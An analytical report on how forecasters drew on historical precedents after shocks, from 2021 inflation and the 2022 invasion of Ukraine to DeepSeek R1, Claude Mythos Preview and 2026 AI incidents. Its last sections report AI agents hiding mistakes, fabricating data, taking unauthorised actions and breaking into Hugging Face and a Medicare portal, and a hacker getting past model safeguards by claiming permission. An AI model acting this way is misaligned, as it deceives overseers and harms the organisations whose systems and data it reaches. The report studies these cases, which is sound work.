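A difference in inflation expectations probably explains much of the error. By the time Volcker took over, Americans had seen prices rise quickly for years and expected this to continue, so employers and workers built it into wages. In July 2021, as Rouse and colleagues showed, long-term inflation expectations in surveys and bond markets were still about where they had been before the pandemic. Economists still disagree about how much of the later fall in inflation was due to higher interest rates and how much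 to supply chains recovering.

Rudd, an economist at the Federal Reserve, examined the rise in inflation that began in the 1960s, the past episode that commentators were discussing most at the time. He found few usable lessons in it, except that monetary policy is difficult.

### Ukraine, 2022

The shock after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 was that Ukraine held out. The invasion itself was not a shock in the sense this report uses, because American and British intelligence had predicted it for months. Forecasters had named their precedents beforehand, which partly explains why the resistance surprised them.

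On 29 January *The Economist* suggested that a Russian advance on Kyiv might be no harder than the American advance on Baghdad in 2003. Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, quote this and many similar forecasts from a database of 181 reports, articles and broadcasts. One analyst thought Russia could devastate Ukraine's army in the east within 30 to 40 minutes, a think tank expected Kyiv to fall in hours, and others predicted days or weeks. Two weeks before the invasion, news reports said that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Congress that Kyiv could fall in 72 hours.

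Russian troops fought for Kyiv for more than five weeks, until 2 April, and then withdrew, according to the Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12*. The war was still going on four years later, as RUSI's *Four Years On* notes.

The comparison with Iraq failed on points the forecast depended on. Cohen and O'Brien point out that sanctions and isolation had weakened Iraq by 2003, and that Russia could not run a continuous, coordinated air campaign as the United States had. By analysts' estimates, Russia was also outnumbered, with a strike force of no more than 100,000 soldiers against about 150,000 in Ukraine's army alone.

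The war between the same two sides in eastern Ukraine was a closer precedent. The front there had hardly moved since 2015, and Ukrainian troops had steadily improved. Analysts knew about that war but gave it little weight. They paid more attention to Syria, where Russia had bombed from the air and Syrians had done most of the ground fighting.

In his foreword to the report, the historian Hew Strachan suggests that a quick conquest followed by a long insurgency seemed so plausible because it was familiar from the American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The phrase "shock and awe", which analysts used for the coming Russian air strikes, came from American doctrine.

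In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, Renz (2023) argues that experts were far from agreed on a quick Russian victory and that many specialists had warned against exaggerating Russia's strength. She blames politicians and pundits, who she says ignored the Russian army until it seized Crimea in 2014 and then overestimated it. In her account, the misleading precedent was Crimea, where Ukraine had not resisted. She also shows that Cohen and O'Brien had each criticized the experts in print in 2022, before their joint report, so they were not neutral judges. Their report describes a remarkable degree of consensus but does not give the share of its 181 sources that forecast a quick victory.

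French military intelligence also disagreed with the Americans. It thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost, according to Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*. It was right about the cost but wrongly concluded that Russia would probably choose another option.

Some analysts have defended the forecast by saying it was nearly right. On the first day, Russian paratroops landed at Hostomel airport, less than 10 kilometres from Kyiv, and Ukrainian defenders held them back for about a day. These analysts argue that if the airport had fallen at once, Russian columns could have reached the government. Cohen and O'Brien answer that a column driving into a large, hostile city would have met the kind of resistance the Russians met in Mariupol. One outcome can't refute a forecast that gave a probability, but most of these forecasts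 gave none, so the forecasters can't now say that they had allowed for the unlikely result.

#### Did the fall of Kabul shape the forecast?

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, six months before the invasion. Days earlier, a US military analysis had predicted that the city could fall within 90 days, according to *Afghanistan's collapse* (Meek, 2021). American forecasters had been too optimistic about the US-backed Afghan government, and that error might well have made officials too pessimistic about the next government with American backing.

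*U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) gives direct evidence that Kabul was on their minds. At a private briefing to intelligence officials a few weeks before the invasion, someone asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was another Winston Churchill or another Ashraf Ghani, the Afghan president who had fled as the Taliban arrived. But the question offered both comparisons, and nothing in the account shows that the officials chose Ghani because of Kabul.

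The timing counts against a large effect. Analysts were already describing Russia as overwhelmingly superior in 2017, when one of them argued in the *New York Times* against sending Ukraine anti-tank missiles, and in 2020, when *The Economist* praised a decade of Russian military reform. The 72-hour figure in the American forecast may instead have come from the Russian plan. Gustafson and colleagues report that intelligence officials assessed in October 2021 that the Russians believed they could take Kyiv in that time.

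Officials who later explained the error also gave other reasons. They had counted weapons that Russia could not use well, and nobody had seen its army fight a major land war since the 1980s. Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said he had doubted Ukraine's will to fight because the country seemed less ready than it should have been. Officials tend to explain their mistakes in ways that sound professional, so they may have left out the influence of Kabul. The best reading is that they first forecast a Russian victory for other reasons, and that the fall of Kabul made it easier to believe that Zelensky's government would collapse.

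#### Did Ukraine's success mislead forecasts for 2023?

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv and retook a large area in days, and in November they recovered the city of Kherson. Expectations were high for the next offensive, which began in June 2023 and aimed to reach the Sea of Azov. It gained a few miles in most places and never got close to the coast.

Responsible Statecraft's *Bad history makes for bad policy on Ukraine* blames analogies with 1905 and 1917, when military defeats led to Russian revolutions. It quotes Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saying on the eve of the offensive that Russian troops lacked leadership and will, and a Ukrainian view that the plan had assumed a Russian soldier who saw a Western tank would "just run away". That assumption sounds more like Kharkiv, where many Russians had run, than like 1917, though the article doesn't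 make this link. Its publisher, the Quincy Institute, had opposed arming Ukraine, so it was likely to look for overconfidence among Ukraine's supporters.

If forecasters were reasoning from Kharkiv, their analogy left out what sceptics had noted at the time, that Russia had few troops in that sector. Russia then called up 300,000 reservists and spent months laying minefields and digging trenches in the south. Anyone who expected a second Kharkiv would have needed a reason to think these defences would not matter.

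Early success did not mislead everyone. A classified American assessment from early 2023, which leaked that April, expected Ukraine to make only modest territorial gains. The government's private forecast was therefore more accurate than its optimistic public one. Milley had a reason to sound confident before an ally's attack, so his remark may have been encouragement rather than a forecast.

The table lists the main forecasts from all four cases.

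| Shock | Precedent, who used it and when | Implied forecast | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | 1918 pandemic; press within about a week, Mathews within about five | A million American deaths | No pandemic | Outcome and reasoning |
| Covid-19, UK | Influenza; government plan from 2011 | 20,000 to 750,000 deaths, with no hope of containment | About 230,000 deaths; some countries contained the virus in 2020 | Reasoning |
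| Covid-19, world economy | SARS; McKibbin, within a month | A loss of up to $160 billion | A loss of more than $5 trillion | Outcome and reasoning |
| Covid-19, Taiwan and South Korea | SARS and MERS; officials, within days or weeks | Early checks, testing and tracing can contain it | Seven and about 900 deaths in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| US inflation, 2021 | 1946 to 1948; White House economists, as prices began to rise | A quick decline, with no date | 23 months at 5% or more | Mainly reasoning: the source itself had lasted about two years |
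| US inflation, 2022 | Volcker's disinflation; Summers, a year into the episode | Two years of 7.5% unemployment, or the equivalent | Inflation fell to 3.0% in a year with unemployment below 4% | Outcome |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Baghdad, 2003; *The Economist*, four weeks before the invasion | Kyiv falls quickly | Russia withdrew from Kyiv after five weeks | Outcome and reasoning |
| Ukraine, 2023 | 1905 and 1917, perhaps also Kharkiv; commentators and some commanders | Russian troops give way | The front hardly moved | Outcome; reasoning too if Kharkiv was the source |

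## Precedents named after surprising AI capabilities

AI companies have also caused shocks, and people have named precedents for them within days. In two recent cases, some of the forecasts are still unresolved. In January 2025 an American investor compared a Chinese AI model with Sputnik. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model it would not release to the public, and sceptics recalled that OpenAI had once withheld a model that turned out to be harmless.

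### DeepSeek R1 and Sputnik

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. It roughly matched o1, one of OpenAI's best models at the time, and anyone could download it for free. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* gives the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, as $5.6 million, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o; hardware, staff and experiments, though, added a lot to DeepSeek's costs. Many investors had assumed that only a handful of very rich companies could build such models.

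On 26 January 2025 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that DeepSeek's R1 model was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). The next day shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, fell 17%.

| Source: Sputnik, 1957 | Target: R1, 2025 |
|---|---|
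| The Soviet Union | China |
| The first satellite | A model that matches one of OpenAI's at a much lower training cost |
| Americans' belief in their technical lead | Investors' belief that American money and chips kept rivals out |
| A rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead | No clear counterpart |
| New agencies and more money for science | A similar mobilisation, still to come |
| Americans reach the Moon first, in 1969 | The United States pulls ahead again, if it mobilises |

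Andreessen's six-word post did not commit him to any outcome, so it was not a forecast by the test suggested earlier for analogies meant to persuade. Hetzner did draw forecasts from the news, writing that China had caught up and might be about to overtake the United States, and that AI companies might not need so many of Nvidia's best chips. The Sputnik analogy supports only the first claim. Americans spent far more on rockets after 1957, so the analogy suggests that spending on chips would rise. The investors who sold Nvidia were reasoning from DeepSeek's efficiency, which has no parallel in the Sputnik story.

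Critics soon disputed the comparison with Sputnik. Huw Roberts, who wrote the RUSI article, saw few meaningful parallels. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips bought before American export controls covered them in October 2023, and its founder had named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge. Roberts thought China was unlikely to surpass the United States in the medium term if progress kept depending on computing power. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan noted that the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek depended on American hardware and research. He also expected demand for chips to keep growing, because people tend to use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently, a pattern economists call Jevons' paradox.

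In *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment* (2025), Kenan Malik argued that comparing DeepSeek's R1 to Sputnik showed more about American neuroses than about DeepSeek. He wrote that R1 was no more advanced than existing models and that its real effect was on the economics of AI. If an American university had built it, he thought, people would have celebrated it without any global tumult. Imagining a different nationality for the developer and asking whether anyone would still think of Sputnik is a good way to check for surface similarity. But nationality isn't always superficial, since it matters a lot to a forecast about military power, though hardly at all to one about chip sales.

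#### What happened next

The American government did not mobilise as it had after Sputnik. The economist Alex Tabarrok compares the two responses in Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*. In the late 1950s the National Science Foundation's funding tripled in a year, Congress passed an education act that paid for more engineers and linguists, and the government set up NASA and the research agency now known as DARPA. In 2025, by contrast, President Trump proposed cutting the foundation's budget by 56% and the National Institutes of Health's by nearly 40%. Private companies did spend heavily, but they had already planned to. The $500 billion Stargate programme of AI infrastructure became public five days before Andreessen's post.

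China has stayed close behind the United States. OpenAI had previewed o1 about four months before R1 came out. A year later the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and did about as well on structured hacking tasks, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. In November 2026 the top three models in Artificial Analysis's ranking were all American, according to the testing company's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Chinese companies do lead in models that anyone can download. So far Roberts has been right, although the "medium term" isn't over. He also described a slower kind of Sputnik moment, in which China gains by using cheap models across its economy, and it is too early to rule that out.

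The fear about chips was wrong. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended on the day of Andreessen's post. In November 2026 it reported $115.8 billion for a quarter, nearly three times as much, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) attributes about 93% of that revenue to data centres. Atalan's forecast came true, but that doesn't prove his mechanism, because companies might have bought just as many chips without DeepSeek's efficiency gains.

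#### How accurate is the memory of Sputnik?

Sputnik did lead to new American agencies and more money, but the popular story, in which the Soviet Union leapt ahead and a panicked United States responded by going to the Moon, is misleading about the gap. The United States launched its own satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Fear of Soviet rockets grew into a belief in a "missile gap", which John F. Kennedy used in his 1960 election campaign. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States had more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union.

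Some of the mobilisation also had other causes. Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Tabarrok's list of responses includes the "new math" in schools, which a group at the University of Illinois had started developing in 1951. It also includes looser immigration rules, though he concedes that Sputnik may not have directly caused those.

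The fuller history of Sputnik would have been a better precedent for R1 than the popular version. The Soviet Union was within a few months of the United States, and Americans overestimated its strength, which is close to what happened with DeepSeek in 2025. One important difference is that the Soviet Union launched a satellite first, while DeepSeek was catching up with an existing model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

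On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that the company's safety policy did not require it to limit the release.

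The announcement surprised people mostly by its timing. Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI forecasting, noted in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* that scores on one hacking test had climbed from 17% to 100% over eighteen months. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Mowshowitz thought the suddenness had surprised Anthropic too.

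People named several precedents in the first two weeks:

| Precedent | Who named it | When | What it implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the model OpenAI withheld in 2019 | A user of the forum Hacker News, then journalists | From 8 April | The danger is small, and the company will release the model within months |
| Early fuzzers, programs that find bugs by feeding software random input | The laboratory | 7 April | A rough period, then an advantage for defenders |
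| The contest for a new standard hash function, which makes digital fingerprints of data (2006), and the search for quantum-proof cryptography (2016) | The laboratory | 7 April | No forecast; a reason to act before the harm arrives |
| The Y2K bug | A technologist | 10 April | Disaster is avoidable if everyone repairs their software in time |
| OpenAI's release of its coding model Codex | A safety researcher at OpenAI | Within about a week | General release is acceptable if the model refuses risky requests or passes them to a weaker one |

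Some writers also drew analogies to nuclear weapons, including Krishnan in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* (2026), Axios in its *Behind the Curtain* column, and a security analyst.

#### What alignment researchers compared it with

AI safety researchers mostly did not look for a past event to use as a comparison. Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, estimated the damage directly, with low confidence, in a post reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Mythos #2*. He guessed that if Anthropic had published the model for anyone to download, it would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with a substantial chance of about a trillion. He guessed that a public release in early March with hurried safeguards would have caused tens of billions. For comparison, Anthropic roughly estimates that all cybercrime costs $500 billion a year. Neither scenario happened, so his estimates can't be checked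 against events.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, cited his company's release of Codex as a precedent when he urged Anthropic to release Mythos, even in a version that refused too often or sent risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic adopted much the same design two months later. That supports the design Barak proposed but not his timing, because the delay gave defenders time to repair software.

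Other people compared the news with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the critic of the phrase "outside view" mentioned earlier. In May 2026 of the scenario, AI can hack at a professional level and a leading AI company has $26 billion in revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue reached about $30 billion in April. *AI 2027* is a forecast, not a past event, so the match doesn't show what will happen with Mythos, but it is a reason to pay attention to the team's other forecasts.

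#### The GPT-2 comparison

GPT-2 could write passable text, and in February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared misuse, such as fake news. It released progressively larger versions, then the full model in November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms did not appear, probably in part because others had built similar models by then. The day after Anthropic's announcement, a Hacker News user reposted a 2019 news article about the decision to withhold GPT-2 (surprisetalk, 2026, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release (2019)*).

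The part of the comparison about release came true quickly. On 9 June, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it had become more confident in its safeguards. When someone makes a risky request about hacking or biology, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. In April, the median date on a prediction market for wide access to Mythos was about the start of September.

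The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the release as proof of a pattern he called "Scare, hype, release". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now work at Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. This overlap is relevant to whether Anthropic would use a warning for publicity, but not to whether the model can break into computers. Anthropic had a motive to seek publicity, since it had filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the June release.

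Marcus also treated the release as a reversal, but Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2 in full, while Anthropic still restricts the versions with fewer safeguards. In October it gave more security professionals, who must qualify for access, the ability to use those versions.

#### Was the model dangerous?

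Critics had started calling the danger exaggerated long before June. In an early reaction, *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play". In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50%, although critics had accused him of alarmism. By 20 May the early fears were "looking overstated", according to Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing attacks.

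The best public check is Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). The research group distinguished between finding a flaw and writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. It combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch explained that some testers had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that other tests were too easy to separate the two models.

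The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the organisations may have found more flaws mainly because they searched more. On curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

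The sceptics also had a weaker argument. The security company AISLE gave eight small, cheap models code containing some of the flaws Mythos had found, and all eight spotted the best-known one. But the researchers had already picked out the few relevant lines for the models, and most of them also reported flaws that did not exist.

The danger was therefore real but uneven. GPT-2 is a poor precedent for Claude Mythos Preview because OpenAI only suspected its model could do harm, while Anthropic had working attacks on real software. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AISI, independently reports a clear improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations, succeeding in three of ten attempts, but it got stuck on another.

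GPT-2 was a better guide to how long holding back a model helps. In 2019 the engineer Chip Huyen said a staged release wasn't very useful because others could easily repeat the work. In 2026 GPT-5.5 came within a few months of Mythos Preview's ability at exploits, and open models were improving fast. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia with modest skills who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both already on sale. He got past the models' safeguards mostly by claiming to have permission.

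#### Why a quiet outcome settles little

No disaster had followed the April announcement by the time Fable 5 came out in June, and Marcus cited this as evidence. But GPT-2 and Y2K both ended quietly, for different reasons. GPT-2 was harmless whatever OpenAI did. Companies and governments spent years repairing the Y2K fault, which made old computers misread the year 2000, before the date arrived. Two quiet months fit both precedents, so they can't show which one is right.

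Dash's *Y2K 2.0* (2026) compared the whole wave of software flaws that AI was uncovering to the millennium bug. Cloud Security Alliance's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is Here* used the same comparison to argue for a coordinated national effort, because Y2K had gone well when governments treated it as a shared problem with a fixed deadline. But Mythos has no deadline, and Y2K had no attackers looking for unrepaired computers. It is also disputed how much the Y2K repairs helped, since some countries that spent much less on them, such as Italy, also had few failures. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful. The repairs will end the problem, as they did in 2000, if software can be made secure once and for all, but they will never end if each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed.

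In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare language models to fuzzers, programs that find software flaws. People had worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but defenders now depend on them. The researchers expect the same with language models, after a period that may be "tumultuous". This is plausible because a company can search its own code before anyone else sees it. However, fuzzers only find flaws, and Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. The forecast also has no date, so a bad few years would not contradict it, and it suits Anthropic, which sells the model.

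### Surface likeness, recency or something else?

Recency explains little about the choice of Sputnik. The launch came before Andreessen was born, and there were newer examples of technology from a rival country alarming Americans. Both events involved a communist rival and a sudden challenge to American technology, but "Sputnik moment" had also become a stock phrase. President Obama used it in 2011 to argue for spending on research, and Mark Milley, then the top American general, said in 2021 that a Chinese missile test was very close to one. Neither led to a response on the scale of 1958. The phrase may have come to mind because it names a category, as Raynal and colleagues would predict, and the model's Chinese origin made that category seem right. This is a guess, because nobody has asked Andreessen's contemporaries what else they thought of.

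GPT-2 was seven years old, so recency can't explain that choice either. The words "too dangerous to release" and the same people at the centre of the story are strong surface cues, which fits how quickly the forum user found it. GPT-2 was also the obvious case, and nearly the only one, for predicting whether a laboratory will release a model it has withheld. Mowshowitz had described it as the only earlier model that a company had withheld in a similar way. Readers objected that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 and other models, but those delays were to prepare a release. People went wrong when they used GPT-2 to judge how dangerous the new model was.

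Barak's use of Codex as a precedent fits recency and personal experience best, since he had just seen his own company do it. The comparison to fuzzers came from specialists who knew the history of security tools, and fuzzers resemble Mythos more in what they do than in how they look. These few choices come from people with different jobs and motives, so they can't show that specialists generally choose better analogies.

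### What is still undecided

The record since June is incomplete. In November 2026, a Fortune headline quoted a security expert's warning of a "vulnpocalypse" after four major American systems failed in six days. Unless attackers using AI caused those failures, they don't undermine the claim that the April alarm was exaggerated.

Companies may also withhold future models for longer. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). If the companies do this, the two-month gap before Fable 5 will be a poor precedent for the next gap.

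A better test of the danger will come when anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview and easily remove its safeguards. In April 2026 Mowshowitz guessed that this would take one to two years. If little happens then, even to hospitals and local governments that rarely update their software, the people who cited GPT-2 will have been right about the danger. If attacks rise sharply and then fall as defenders catch up, the fuzzers will have been the better precedent.

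## Precedents named around AI incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was more capable. Reports of other incidents followed, and by autumn the precedent people named most prominently was a nuclear accident.

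### What people mean by an AI Chernobyl

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the most definite forecast. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes him as saying, in an interview the Guardian published on 3 November, that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He imagined an AI-powered attack on the energy supply rather than a reactor accident. The attack would bring down the financial system or power grids for an extended period, but he thought the world could recover.

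Hinton claimed that the disaster will happen by the end of 2027 and that it "may be enough to make people really pay attention". The 1986 Chernobyl accident is relevant only to the second claim, because the failure of a badly designed Soviet reactor isn't evidence of how likely an attack on a power grid is.

He also had a cause to promote. In October he had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. His remark still counts as a forecast because he predicted an event by a deadline.

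Other people have used the name for different events. In mid-2026 several headlines said that researchers feared a "Chernobyl moment". These headlines appear to come from a single remark, not a study. According to a WIRED podcast, Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the journalist Will Knight that almost everyone in AI could agree that it "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". He was expressing a wish and gave no probability. By 1 July the Ukrainian magazine Focus had retold the remark in *Чернобыльский момент* (Кадук, 2026), under a headline about researchers who feared a catastrophe that would change the world.

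Knight thought an AI Chernobyl would be either a sudden crash in financial markets or a hacking spree by an AI agent that caused a major international incident. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) had used the Chernobyl accident to warn that China's haste could lead to disaster. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* summarises a report in The Economist that AI company bosses worry a catastrophe would turn the public against their technology. A market crash would fulfil Knight's version but not Hinton's, so anyone who wants to check these forecasts later has to record which event each person had in mind.

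### How likely is the disaster?

The "cyber Pearl Harbor", a devastating surprise attack through computer networks, is a more useful precedent for Hinton's first claim. ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* notes that people have predicted one since the early 2000s and none has happened. Hackers did cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, but for six hours at most, far less than Hinton described.

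A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns this record into a starting probability. If an event has not happened in n years, and nothing else is known about how often it happens, the chance that it happens next year is

1 / (n + 2)

With n = 25, this gives 1/27, or about 3.7%. For the 14 months between Hinton's interview and the end of 2027, it gives a little over 4%, or odds of about 1 to 22. New evidence would have to multiply those odds by 22 to make the disaster 50% likely, and by about 200 to make it 90% likely.

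AI agents can now break into companies without anyone telling them to. The people who failed to mount a cyber Pearl Harbor for 25 years did not have such tools, which might justify abandoning the old record altogether. But a blackout that lasts for weeks requires more than a break-in. In 2015 the Ukrainian power companies restored supply within hours by sending crews to work the switches by hand. If the incidents of 2026 multiply the odds by five, which is a large adjustment, the chance rises to about 18%. That is high enough to justify expensive precautions, but much lower than Hinton's wording suggests.

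### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its AI systems in September under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). The six cases published that month arose while the company was training or evaluating models. They included attempts to hide mistakes, made-up data and unauthorised actions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

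On 6 October Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had forecast that none of the remaining cases would be as severe as those already public. Ten days later the company published four more, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical and had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Altman's forecast may still be right, because the Hugging Face break-in may have been worse. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June.

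In June, one of OpenAI's agents also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Nineteen cases do not give a failure rate, because outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents carried out. A company that starts looking for incidents and publishing them will also report more of them even if its models behave no worse. Several of the known cases did little harm, so anyone who forecasts a disaster from them has to argue that small incidents lead to large ones. Akhil Bhardwaj makes this argument in an opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He writes that unless companies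 take care, it is only a matter of time before such an incident shuts down an electricity grid or a water system, or causes mass misdiagnosis.

Nuclear history offers some support. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open there too, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted. Chernobyl also had a forerunner, a 1975 accident at a reactor of the same type near Leningrad.

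But people found these forerunners by looking back from a disaster, and thousands of minor reactor faults have not led to one. A more useful question is whether the people responsible fixed the cause, which they mostly hadn't after Davis-Besse. For the AI incidents, a forecaster would want to know whether the same kind of failure recurs in later models and how long each company takes to notice. Months of delay in noticing critical incidents are a worse sign than the number 19.

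### Do accidents bring regulation?

Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both led to new rules, but narrower ones than people tend to remember. The table adds three other well-known nuclear accidents.

| Accident | What followed within about two years | What did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | No public response, because the government kept it secret | Outsiders learned the details only in the 1970s |
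| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | A law that required licences for reactors, and a new inspectorate | The law exempted the authority that ran Windscale |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | A pause of about a year in new operating licences, and stricter rules on training and emergency plans | The five-member regulatory commission survived, although a presidential inquiry wanted to replace it |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Two treaties, on early warning and emergency help, within five months; Italian voters turned against nuclear power | The plant's other reactors restarted, and the last ran until 2000 |
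| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | A new Japanese regulator; Germany closed eight reactors | Japan began restarting reactors in 2015 |

Four of the five accidents led to new rules or institutions, which supports the claim that an accident would bring some regulation. The cases are few, though, and people remember some accidents partly because governments responded to them, so the true share may be lower.

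Responses to nuclear accidents seem to have depended less on the number of deaths than on how visible the accident was and whether it happened under the government's own authority. Three Mile Island caused no detectable deaths, yet it changed American regulation far more than Chernobyl did. After Chernobyl, American regulators concluded that their rules needed no immediate changes. Kyshtym contaminated a large area and forced thousands of people from their homes, but it drew no public response. If visibility does matter more than deaths, an AI company that discloses an incident months later makes regulation less likely, even when the incident is serious.

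People also credit accidents with changes that were already under way. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The accident made a recovery harder, but it did not start the decline. A forecaster who expects an AI accident to slow the industry because they believe Three Mile Island stopped the building of reactors is relying on a mistaken account of what happened.

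A bigger problem with the mapping is that in every country in the table, the government already owned or licensed the nuclear industry when the accident happened. Three Mile Island led an existing regulator to tighten its rules. Hinton's forecast would mostly require governments to create such powers over AI, which takes longer. Similarly, the Chernobyl treaties came quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed for almost 30 years and could host the talks, and because the treaties required little beyond warning and help.

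Two less famous precedents are closer to the events Knight described. In November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disabled thousands of them, though he said he had not intended to disable any. Within weeks the US defence research agency funded an emergency response team, but nobody started licensing software. In May 2010 American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes, partly because of automated trading. Five weeks later regulators approved automatic pauses in trading in individual shares. Both quick responses were sensible, but each addressed only the kind of failure that had just happened.

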